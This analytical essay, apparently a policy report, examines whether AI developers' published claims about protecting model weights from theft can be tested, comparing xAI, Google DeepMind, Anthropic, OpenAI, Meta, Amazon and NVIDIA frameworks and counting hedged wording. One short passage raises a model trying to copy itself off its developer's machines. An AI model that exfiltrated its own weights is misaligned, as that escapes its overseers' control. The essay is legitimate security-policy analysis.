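In the framework it published on 30 December 2025, xAI wrote that its standards were "sufficient to prevent" the theft of its "critical model information" by "a motivated non-state actor". This goes beyond listing safeguards to claim an outcome, and the claim is unusually bold. RAND says only that SL3 security can probably thwart cybercrime syndicates, while xAI wrote without that qualifier, as if every criminal gang, rival company and lone hacker would fail.

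One theft by any of these attackers would refute xAI's claim. The word "motivated" does little to narrow it, since anyone who went to the trouble of stealing the weights was motivated. The main ambiguity is in "critical model information", which must include the weights, but xAI doesn't say whether it includes anything else, such as the source code.

xAI first published the sentence in August 2025. The next week its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an engineer had downloaded and stolen the company's entire code repository. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, cited this in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) as a reason to disbelieve the sentence. He argued that a company that is very vulnerable to its employees is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can bribe or hack an employee. He added that even Google doesn't claim the level of security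 that xAI did.

This is good evidence against xAI's claim but does not refute it. xAI could answer that code is not critical model information, or that the claim covered only outsiders. If xAI had written "weights and source code" and "anyone, including our staff", Musk would have refuted the claim in public. xAI published the same sentence again four months later and replaced the document in June 2026.

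If a criminal group stole xAI's weights, the public would learn that the claim was false only if xAI noticed the theft, investigators identified the thieves, and somebody announced it. If the chances of these steps were 1 in 2, 1 in 2 and 1 in 4, the public would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding out. The last chance is low because SB 53 doesn't require xAI to report a theft that injures nobody.

### Fact, plan or advice

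To know whether a developer's weights are safe from criminals today, a reader needs a present-tense statement about that developer. xAI wrote one, but most of the other sentences about attackers are either plans that take effect when a model becomes dangerous enough or advice to the whole industry.

Google DeepMind gives advice. For each dangerous ability in version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends a minimum level of security that the whole field should apply:

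- **Security level 2+** for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.
- **Security level 3** for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress.
- **Security level 4** for models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI.

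Each numbered security level in Google DeepMind's framework means security "generally aligned with" the RAND level of the same number. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND listed for each level. It also says that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but that security above level 2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation. If a state stole such a model from Google, the theft would not contradict anything in that passage.

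The closest thing to a commitment is Google DeepMind's rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A model that has reached one of these thresholds meets the rule's security condition if Google has applied the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One reason Google can give for that assessment is that its security matches what others apply to similar models. So if every rival protected its best model at SL2, Google could continue at SL2 with a model for which it recommends level 4. A theft would not refute the rule, but an insider could refute it by showing that Google went ahead without either the recommended level or the assessment.

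Google has also made a plainer claim outside the framework. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind says it has implemented SL2. He finds this entirely credible, though Google gave no reasons for it. The claim is about the present and modest enough that a few thefts by ordinary professional criminals would be strong evidence against it.

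Anthropic made the most careful attempt to say which attackers it meant. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, required more protection once a model crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic would then check whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This was the ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic divided the possible thieves into two groups:

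- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees with no access to the systems that process weights, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about); employees who have access to those systems or can request it; and insiders whom a state has compromised.

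Anthropic excluded the strongest outside groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. It excluded insiders because the weapons scenario it feared involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its training than by stealing it.

This was a plan in the policy and became a claim about the present in May 2025, when Anthropic reported on how it was implementing the standard. Anthropic says fairly exactly which thieves it means but claims only to be "highly protected" from them, while xAI is vague about the thieves but uses the absolute phrase "sufficient to prevent". A sentence that combined Anthropic's list with xAI's phrase would be the easiest to refute, which may be why nobody has published one.

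Version 3.4, from July 2026, no longer contains the list. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", but adds that it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting. An auditor could try to show that Anthropic broke this promise by weakening the controls since May 2025, though Anthropic could argue that a replacement was just as strong. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the security measures in place on a stated date, and to either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures. An insider could catch a departure that Anthropic didn't report.

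In version 3.4, Anthropic says that once models can automate top research teams, it will fund and complete "moonshot" projects that look for ways to reach unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. An insider could show that Anthropic never ran the projects, but a theft by a state would not break the promise, because Anthropic promises only the research. It names a level of protection against such attackers only in its advice to the industry, which says developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can stand in for world-leading weapons specialists or automate top research teams. The level needed also depends on who has joined a credible safety regime, because developers would need to defend only against the strongest plausible attackers outside it. If two rival companies both joined, neither would have to treat the other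 as a threat to its weights.

Meta names hardly any attackers in its plans. If it rates a model as high risk, it will start "protocols for heightened access controls" and add security protections to prevent theft and tampering. It makes a weaker promise for critical-risk models, which are more dangerous, applying the same access controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta distinguishes state from non-state attackers, and skilled from unskilled ones, when it considers who might misuse a model, but not when it considers who might steal one. In its present-tense sentence about a baseline of controls, it refers only to "internal and external threat actors", which covers every possible thief, and it doesn't claim that any of them would fail.

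According to METR, Microsoft grades a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft tied security to those grades and promised to protect models graded high against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It thus named the attackers it planned to withstand, though it revised the document a year later. OpenAI describes the security it wants for highly capable models but, as Stein-Perlman notes, doesn't say which attackers it thinks it can withstand.

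| Statement | Attackers it names | What it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Any "motivated non-state actor" | Claim about the present | One theft by such an actor |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Advice to the field | No theft from Google would |
| Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2 | Mostly opportunistic professionals | Claim about the present | A few thefts by such people |
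| Anthropic, version 2.2 (ASL-3) | A list, with exclusions | Plan, then a claim about the present from May 2025 | Thefts by attackers on the list |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (ASL-3 protections) | None | Promise to keep up existing measures | Weaker measures than before |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (SL4) | The strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime | Advice to the industry | No theft from Anthropic would |
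| Meta, version 2 (high risk) | None | Plan triggered by a risk rating | A high-risk model without the new protocols |
| Microsoft, February 2025 (high risk) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Plan triggered by a risk grade | Thefts of a high-risk model by such attackers |

### Who took the file?

Whether a stolen file disproves a claim to withstand a given kind of attacker depends on who stole it. An encryption claim is easier to disprove, because an auditor only has to find a readable file, regardless of who put it there.

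Suppose a developer claims that its security stops criminals but makes no claim about states. The developer puts the chance that criminals will steal the weights in a given year at 1%, and a sceptic puts it at 10%. Both put the chance of theft by a state at 10%. Somebody then discovers a theft but can't tell who did it. Ignoring the small chance of two thefts in a year, the probability of a theft was 11% on the developer's estimate and 20% on the sceptic's, so the discovery favours the sceptic's estimate by only about 1.8 to 1.

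The theft favours the sceptic by 10 to 1 if investigators are certain that criminals did it, and is not evidence either way if they are certain that a state did it. But investigators are seldom certain. Suppose they correctly blame criminals for 80% of criminal thefts and wrongly blame them for 20% of state thefts. The probability that they will announce a criminal theft is then 2.8% on the developer's account (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) and 10% on the sceptic's, so the announcement favours the sceptic by about 3.6 to 1.

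States sometimes disguise their work. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained forged clues pointing to North Korea. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The investigators in that case had the resources of several governments and security companies. If model weights were stolen, the developer would hold most of the logs, and it would have a reason to prefer the theory that a state did it, because its published claim would then not have been shown false.

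Some thefts are also easier to detect than others. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft, and one who wants to sell the weights has to tell buyers. A spy who wants to use the model has no reason to tell anyone. A claim about criminals is therefore easier to refute than a claim about states, which was an advantage of xAI's sentence. A claim to have reached SL5 would be the most valuable security claim a developer could make, and the hardest to refute.

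### Where one kind of attacker ends

Even when investigators know who the thief was, people may disagree about which kind of attacker that person is. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recalled that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. Such an insider could also be working for a rival company or a foreign government. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, an engineer who took weights for a rival might count as part of a corporate espionage team, which was in scope, or as an employee with access, who was not.

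In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to show from the wording of Anthropic's security commitments alone that the company was breaking them. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argues that because Anthropic stores its model weights on other companies' computers, its security is at most as good as theirs. The commitments covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic had said it would document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same standard. Habryka concluded that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams inside the companies that host its weights, and that it probably couldn't.

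Much of the argument was about what "insider" meant. Everyone Habryka had asked took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. But Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, and a data centre manager at Amazon or Google might have that access and so be out of scope.

People at Anthropic gave replies that are hard to reconcile. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, said the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments and had made no exceptions for them. In separate replies, Anthropic said that the scenario Habryka described was out of scope, and that the standard did cover partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. Habryka said the standard still excluded hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, and that a reader of the policy would not have expected this.

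This shows that a theft couldn't have settled whether Anthropic's statement was true. If a manager at a hosting company had copied the weights, Habryka would have called the promise broken, and Anthropic could have answered that the manager was a sophisticated insider. There would be a similar dispute if criminals tricked an Anthropic engineer into giving up a password, because the statement covered the criminals but not the engineer. This doesn't show that Anthropic's security was poor, and one commenter fairly objected that Habryka hadn't identified any weakness in the additional controls that companies use to limit what their hosts can do.

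The set of attackers a statement covers can also change over time. Anthropic estimated that about ten non-state groups could build new attacks from zero-days, and excluded them from its statement. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said somebody had used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Today's models are far stronger. If ordinary criminals can now find zero-days with an AI model's help, an exclusion based on that skill could cover hundreds of groups instead of ten. Anthropic's statement would then be easier to keep and less useful to the reader, even though its wording stayed the same. xAI's statement would become harder to keep and more useful, because it covered all non-state attackers however capable they became.

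A model may also try to copy itself off the developer's machines. Google DeepMind relies on its security measures to protect against this, but RAND's scale grades groups of people by their skill, time and money. It isn't obvious which grade fits a model that already runs on those machines.

### What "probably" allows

RAND defines its levels with words such as "probably" and "most", so a single theft doesn't refute a claim to have reached one. How many thefts would refute it depends on the number assigned to "probably". Suppose it means that at least four attempts in five fail. One success in one attempt would then have a chance of up to 20%, so it could easily be bad luck. Two successes in two attempts would have a chance of at most 4%, which most people would take as good evidence against the claim. Three or more successes in five attempts would have a chance of at most about 6%.

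Showing that such a claim is false requires a count of the attempts, which outsiders don't have. The developer doesn't have a full count either, because its logs mix serious attempts with thousands of trivial ones, and a careful attacker who gives up may leave no trace. Even a known breach may not disprove the claim that SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals, because the group that got through may be one of the few it was never meant to stop.

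Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), complain that none of the five frameworks they reviewed provides for estimating probabilities. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, and are mostly concerned with the overall risk of catastrophe. They recommend stating a number, even if it's a guess, and then updating it, as they say NASA and other mature organisations do.

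For theft, the advice is useful because replacing "probably" with a number makes the claim testable. If a developer said there was a 2% chance each year that criminals would steal its weights, and they did so in two of the next three years, the chance of that under its own estimate would be about 1 in 850. A single theft would be weaker evidence against the estimate, and a year without a theft would be almost no evidence for it, for the reasons set out earlier. Developers may reply that nobody knows the probability, which is true, but a developer that writes "highly protected" has already made an estimate without stating it.

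### Hiring the attacker

A red-team exercise removes the doubts about attribution, detection and the number of attempts. The developer can also give the team the resources of a stated kind of attacker. RAND describes its third category, which SL3 should withstand, as roughly ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. A large developer can easily afford such a team. Matching the fourth category, with about a hundred people, a year and $10 million, would be expensive but possible, while nobody is going to fund a realistic copy of the fifth.

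If a team of ten with a $1 million budget stole a dummy file that xAI guarded exactly like its weights, the theft would show that xAI's sentence is false. The team wouldn't be criminals, but "sufficient to prevent" is a claim about what criminals could do, and the team would have shown that they could steal the file. The conditions of the exercise limit what a theft proves, though. Companies often let a team start with a foothold inside the network, to save the weeks it would take to get one. A team that succeeds from there has refuted the claim that the company can stop an intruder who is already inside. It hasn't shown that criminals can get that far, although for most large companies that is a reasonable assumption. The company could also object that the team received documents no real thief would have.

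If the team fails to get the file, the result refutes a critic's claim that any competent criminal group could take the weights, since one competent group could not. It gives the developer's claim some support but doesn't prove it, because the next group may try something else. Collman and colleagues point out that covering 99% of the ways in can mean stopping only 1% of the attacks if the attacker searches for the gaps. An exercise is more convincing if the team chooses its own methods than if the company gives it a list of systems to test.

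The frameworks mention such exercises without committing the companies to much. Google DeepMind says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, and that the measures for level 2+ "may include" red-teaming that simulates advanced persistent threat groups, which are long-running hacking teams often backed by states. Because the wording is "may include", the company could skip this red-teaming and still say that it had reached the level. Anthropic's version 2.2 was more specific about who the testers should be, but it required the company only to develop plans for audits and tests. An auditor who found a good plan but no completed test could not have called that criterion unmet.

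A developer also cannot authorise a red team to attack another company's property. A team hired by Anthropic would need permission from Amazon or Google to attack the data centres that hold Anthropic's weights, and it is hard to imagine either company letting the team try to recruit its managers. So a red team probably would not have answered Habryka's question.

Outsiders learn from an exercise only if somebody reports the result. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI could support its security claim by letting an auditor examine its security and comment publicly without revealing sensitive details, by publishing test results with those details removed, or at least by explaining why it believed the claim. Published results would let readers compare the testing team's budget and starting point with the attacker named in the claim. A summary stating only that the company had passed would add little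 to the claim.

### The strongest attackers

More broadly, Stein-Perlman argues that no developer has a credible plan to secure the models that will matter most, those that can greatly speed up AI research. He says the published plans stop at about SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful models, which would leave those models open to theft by the most capable states. He also thinks reaching SL5 in much less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk agreed that the leading companies were not on track even to have the option of SL5.

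Some of this is truer now than when he wrote it. Anthropic once planned for a standard that would stop theft by states. It now promises only to research the problem, and recommends SL4 to the industry.

Anthropic itself gives the best reply, in version 3.4. It argues that the danger to the world depends on all the developers together. If one company slowed down to build extreme security while the others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore considers it more honest to say what the whole industry should do than to make a promise that competition would force it to break. Google DeepMind makes nearly the same argument when it says that the whole field must adopt level 4.

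Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main burden of security is the time it takes from everyone, and that employees resist even ordinary measures such as company phones. Meta says that a model can't be actively developed under the strictest limits on access to its weights. Brundage is nevertheless more hopeful than Stein-Perlman. He accepts that holding off state attackers is very hard, but thinks weights are a good thing to try to protect.

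Stein-Perlman largely accepts the point about competition. He says SL5 needs coordination, and he asks companies to state what security they would want if they had no competitors and to admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's advice to the industry partly meets the first request, though it names SL4 and he would want SL5. Anthropic also says that if it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will hold itself to the industry standard and delay development if necessary. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic has such a lead, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to judge this itself.

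The argument from competition explains why a company won't promise to reach SL4 on its own. But the company could still say which attackers it can withstand today, because describing its present security would not slow its research. It could also set a dated goal. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap that includes security goals. It calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" but says it will report whether it meets them. If one goal were to withstand an independent exercise on the scale of RAND's fourth category by a given date, and to publish the outcome, Stein-Perlman would have a plan he could check.

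## Which wordings leave nothing to test?

In its table of safeguards, OpenAI writes that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged". Provisioning means giving an employee permission to reach the weights through an interface. The statement is true whether or not OpenAI logs these grants, because it describes only what might happen.

Few hedges are as complete as this one, and many appear in sentences that also contain something an auditor could check. One way to find sentences that leave nothing to check is to imagine two developers, one careful with its model weights and one careless, and ask whether both could publish the same sentence without lying. If they could, inspecting their safeguards would not show the sentence to be false for either.

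Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. These complaints involve several kinds of wording, and a drafter would have to fix each kind differently.

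### Standards that the developer judges

OpenAI introduces its table with the words "We implement appropriate security mitigations to meet the goals described above." An auditor could call the safeguards poor but couldn't show that this sentence is false, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate. The careless developer could publish it too, since it presumably considers its few safeguards appropriate.

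"Adequate", "rigorous" and "tightly" also leave nothing to test. OpenAI writes that "Access is tightly managed", and xAI used the same four words a month later. In the framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, Naver promised "appropriate guardrails" for risky systems.

The company's own judgement can be harder to spot. Amazon writes that all frontier model development in its cloud accounts meets "the required security bar for careful configuration and management". The word "required" suggests that somebody else imposed the bar, but Amazon sets it and doesn't say what it is, so the statement would still be true if Amazon lowered the bar.

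Comparisons and superlatives can be tested only against a baseline. Cohere (2025) lists its access controls and adds that internal access to unreleased weights is "even more strenuously restricted". An auditor could test this by comparing the two sets of rules, but it would be true even if 500 people could reach Cohere's ordinary systems and 499 could reach the weights.

On its website, G42 summarises the third of its four security levels as encryption, access controls that involve several people, and a "zero-trust" design, which verifies the sender of every request, even inside the network. An auditor could look for these measures. The summary of the fourth level, for the most dangerous models, is only "Maximum security measures", which gives an auditor nothing to look for. The goals in the full framework, as METR quotes them, don't distinguish the two levels either, because at both levels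 security should resist "concerted attempts" at theft with support from state programmes.

### Loose references to somebody else's standard

Citing an outside standard may not make a security statement testable, because the developer doesn't control the standard but does choose the verb that connects it to its own practice.

A company that satisfied 60 of the 110 requirements in the second revision of NIST SP 800-171 couldn't truthfully write that it "meets" them. It could probably write "aligned with", since nobody has said how many gaps alignment allows, and certainly "based on", which xAI uses. A company that satisfied none of the requirements, but whose managers had read them and used one or two of the ideas, could write "informed by". OpenAI describes its approach to safety risks as "informed by" several standards, including ISO 42001.

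Cohere writes, "We align our program to SOC 2 Type II and other recognized frameworks". A company can organise its security around SOC 2 without ever being audited, so the absence of an audit report wouldn't refute the sentence. Cohere has cited a SOC 2 report elsewhere, so it is odd that it uses the weaker verb "align" here.

Google DeepMind has a better excuse for its loose link to RAND's levels. It quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer can hardly claim to comply with benchmarks that RAND says aren't meant for compliance, but it could still publish its own list of measures for each level.

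### Purpose in place of result

Amazon writes that its security measures for dangerous models "are designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights". Cohere's core controls are "designed to protect" it from cyber risks, and OpenAI's security programme is "structured to protect" critical assets. All three statements would remain true even if somebody stole each company's weights, because they describe the purpose of the measures rather than their effect.

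An investigator could refute such a claim only with evidence about the company's intentions, such as an internal memo showing that it bought a product to satisfy its insurer and never expected the product to protect the weights. Such a memo may exist, but an auditor can't count on finding it.

The word "designed" is less of a problem when outsiders can examine the design. Amazon writes that it designed Nitro, the hardware system beneath its cloud servers, so that no person can get access to Nitro's components or the main system board. It adds that outside reviewers have validated this, and links to a public report by the security firm NCC Group. A reader can find out what the reviewers looked at. Unlike the phrase "designed to protect," Amazon's claim is specific about what the design rules out, so a researcher who found a way in would refute it.

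### Permission, and lists of examples

The word "may" is harmless when it describes what a thief might do. When a company uses it about its own safeguards, it permits itself to do something without saying whether it does. OpenAI also writes, outside its security section, that it maintains a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan that "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable". That is true whether the plan covers the theft of weights or no reportable incident at all. Google DeepMind writes that its overall security "may commonly exceed the baseline levels recommended here", which is true whether it exceeds them every day or never.

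*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that engineering teams at NVIDIA "are permitted to deploy controls that are relevant to their products". This would still be true if a team deployed no controls.

Lists of examples also leave nothing to test. OpenAI, for instance, puts "e.g." before multi-party approval. Google DeepMind uses such lists at several security levels, each building on the one below. Its recommended level 4 "may include mitigations aligned with" levels 2+ and 3, plus further measures such as isolating the weights. Level 3 "may include" mitigations aligned with level 2+, plus others. Level 2+ builds on RAND's SL2 with additional measures that "may include, for example," background checks and dedicated insider risk teams. Together, these definitions name about a dozen sensible measures, but Google DeepMind doesn't say that a level must contain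 any of them. It also adopts the goals of RAND's SL2 without the concrete measures.

### Conditions that only the developer can meet

Amazon promises strong measures "Upon determining that an Amazon model has reached a Critical Capability Threshold", such as the ability to reliably guide a non-expert through making and using a weapon of mass destruction. The duty depends on Amazon's own determination, so if poor tests missed the ability, the company would not have to add the measures. If an outside scientist later demonstrated the ability, that would show that the tests had failed, but not that Amazon had broken its security promise. Amazon does commit to running the tests during training and before deployment, so an insider could catch it skipping them.

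Magic, a small developer of coding models, will adopt its security measures "if and when we observe evidence" of the dangerous abilities, according to the text METR quotes. The measures should then make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors", but Magic gives no date for protection against state-level actors.

NVIDIA's condition is harder to meet. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence", so a model that only equalled the best wouldn't count. They also write that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development. When they published the document, its security statement was therefore vacuously true, because it covered no model whose weights NVIDIA could have failed to protect.

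NVIDIA's main promise on the subject is that, if it did build such a model, it would "initially" restrict access to the weights to "essential personnel" and make sure that "rigorous security protocols are in place". "Initially" could mean for a day, and NVIDIA would judge who was essential and what was rigorous.

A security commitment can also depend on what other companies do. One rule lets Google DeepMind accept security that matches its rivals'. If two developers both adopted this rule and compared themselves only with each other, both could weaken their security without breaking it. To apply the rule honestly, Google would also need to know how well its rivals protect their weights, and much of the public evidence is sentences like "Access is tightly managed".

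Google DeepMind can also satisfy its security condition by assessing that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This is reasonable for a modest model, but the clause also covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating the work of any AI research team at Google. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new level 2+ but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". That seems right, and the reliance is greatest in these clauses.

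The broadest condition lets a company change course. Google DeepMind and xAI both write, "We may change our approach over time". Under that wording, a critic who finds that a safeguard has disappeared can complain only that the company didn't announce the change.

### Documents that outsiders cannot read

The last kind of hedge can appear in a definite sentence. xAI promises to maintain a Security Goal, and an insider could check that this document exists. xAI says that it identifies the attackers its measures are "designed to protect against", but these include sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors", which together cover nearly everyone who might steal weights.

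xAI has only told the reader which groups the document names. The document could set a goal of withstanding phishing emails from state-sponsored actors and leave everything more serious to a later version, and the published sentence would still be accurate. Any testable claim is in the document, which the AI Office should be able to read because xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code.

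OpenAI similarly says that it triages and investigates incidents "as appropriate according to the procedures described in the AIRP", its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It doesn't promise to publish that plan or the one for cybersecurity incidents. After a theft, an employee with the plan could tell whether OpenAI had followed it, but a member of the public wouldn't know what the plan required.

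### How often the hedges occur

The table counts hedges in the security passages of three current frameworks: section 3 of OpenAI's, section 2.4 of xAI's, and section 2.1.1 of Google DeepMind's. The rule is mechanical, so that anybody can repeat the count:

- Only the words listed in the table count, each time they appear.
- "May" counts only when it concerns the developer's own measures.
- "Including" doesn't count, in keeping with the drafting rule that Zhu adopts.
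- An unpublished document counts once.
- Headings and footnotes are left out, and each full sentence inside OpenAI's table counts as a sentence.

| Kind of hedge | Words counted | OpenAI | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard the developer judges | appropriate, reasonable, adequate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loose reference | aligned with, in line with, based on, informed by | 1 | 1 | 1 |
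| Purpose | designed to, structured to, intended to, aims to | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Permission | may | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| List of examples | non-exhaustive, e.g., such as, for example | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Condition or exception | by default, unless, otherwise, evolve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unpublished document | | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total hedges** | | **7** | **5** | **6** |
| **Sentences with at least one** | | **7 of 18** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 9** |

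Across the three passages, 15 of 34 sentences (44%) contain at least one hedge. With so few sentences, the differences between the companies mean little. xAI's total is low mostly because it wrote so little.

The rule misses wordings that leave the developer to judge its own security, such as "tightly managed" and Google DeepMind's "state-of-the-art security mitigations". It also covers only the selected passages. Google DeepMind scores zero for "adequate" in its security section, but its section on accepting risk uses the word three times, each time about a level of security that Google itself assesses. The rule also counts some harmless hedges, such as OpenAI's "non-exhaustive", which leaves every listed item in force.

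For comparison, the same rule finds two hedges in the ten sentences where Amazon lists the key elements of its existing security. One is a "such as" before two kinds of log. The other is a "based on" that only names the hardware system its servers use, so it doesn't make the statement harder to check. The rule misses the vague phrase "required security bar" in the same passage. Even so, the passage shows that a large developer can describe its controls mostly in plain statements.

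### When a hedge is accurate

Some of these words are needed to keep the statements true. If Amazon deleted "designed to" and wrote that its measures prevent unauthorised access to the weights, it would be claiming a certainty that no company has. RAND put "probably" in the definitions of its security levels for the same reason.

Google DeepMind gives reasons for its caution. It expects its measures to "evolve substantially" because AI security is an area of active research. It also says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, since security hinders innovation. NVIDIA has so many different models that Simkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to map specific controls to risks and enforce them across every type.

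These are good reasons to hedge about attackers, the future, or hundreds of products at once, but much weaker reasons to hedge about what a company does today with its most valuable files. OpenAI can't know whether a spy will get in, but it can quickly find out whether it logs grants of access to the weights. If it logs them on some systems and not others, it could say which. So "designed to prevent" is usually an honest hedge, but "may be monitored and logged" usually means that the author chose not to say what the company does.

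Changing threats are a reason to date a description and revise it, but they don't explain leaving it out. Amazon's appendix, from February 2025, says that staff must re-authenticate with a hardware token at least once a day and that Amazon keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least 10 years. Amazon hasn't replaced the document since. It may simply have neglected it, but daily logins and record-keeping aren't the sort of measures that one new attack makes obsolete. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Their criteria go well beyond security, but some company had already written each of those better passages under the same uncertainty as the rest.

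A hedge can make a statement easier to check if someone other than the author decides where it applies. Amazon requires background checks for employment "to the extent possible under local law". A local lawyer could say what the law allows, and if Amazon skipped a lawful check, the statement would be false.

The word "appropriate" has the strongest defence, because courts and regulators regularly test it. EU data protection law requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect personal data. In October 2020 Britain's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million under the same rules, after an attacker accessed the details of more than 400,000 customers. The regulator identified measures the airline could have used at the time, such as tighter limits on access and a second proof of identity at login. British Airways could not avoid the fine just by saying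 that it had considered its measures appropriate.

Common practice doesn't always protect a company either. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices.

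So the reply holds when an outsider has a standard to compare against and can see what the company did. For airline logins, the regulator could draw on published guidance, thousands of comparable companies and a publicly known breach. For model weights, there are only a handful of developers to compare, and they mostly keep their practice private and describe it in words like "appropriate". An auditor who tried to establish common practice from the frameworks would be comparing those words, not what the companies do.

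Vague security wording is easier to check under the EU Code than under California's SB 53. The Code's requirement of "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" is also vague, but an appendix lists specific measures, such as 256-bit encryption. The AI Office can ask a signatory which of these it has adopted and what replaced the rest, which gives it a basis for judging whether security is "appropriate". SB 53 has no such list, so California's attorney general would have to bring in experts to argue about the standard, and the developer would bring in its own.

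A duty to have appropriate security also differs from a statement that one has it, which looks like an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court said that an opinion can be actionable if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. A court that took the same approach to SB 53 would want to know what the company's security staff believed. An email from the head of security calling the protection of the weights hopeless would then be strong evidence against a claim of "appropriate" security, much stronger than an auditor's finding that the protection was merely worse than a rival's.

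Legislators could avoid disputes over vague wording by requiring detail. A bill text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer's safety and security protocol to let the developer "or a third party" "readily ascertain" whether the developer has followed it, though lawmakers may have changed that wording since. Under such a rule, a protocol that promised only "appropriate" measures would fall short as soon as the company published it, and nobody would need to inspect its servers to tell.

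## What happens to a checkable statement when the document is revised?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Anyone could have checked this promise when the first ASL-3 model came out by looking for a published definition. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew the promise, explaining in its changelog that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into levels. Two months later it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and no public definition of ASL-4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

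Anthropic broke no promise that was still in force. A developer holds its own records, so it usually learns before anyone else that it is about to miss a commitment, and it can rewrite the commitment in time. For example, a developer might be about to break four of its twenty checkable promises. If it rewrites three of those four before an auditor arrives, the auditor finds one broken promise and reports that the developer kept 95% of its promises, instead of 80%.

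Developers need to revise these documents, for example when somebody breaks an encryption method that the text names. But a revision does not excuse an earlier breach. If 51 people had permission to copy the weights on 3 March, when the published limit was 50, the statement was false that day, even if the company raised the limit to 200 a week later. To show this, an investigator needs the text in force on 3 March as well as the access records.

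### Counting silent changes

Zhu's study, published in September 2026, measures how much a reader can learn about revisions from what developers publish about them. It covers the twelve developers with frameworks, seven of which had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting as a commitment any sentence in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

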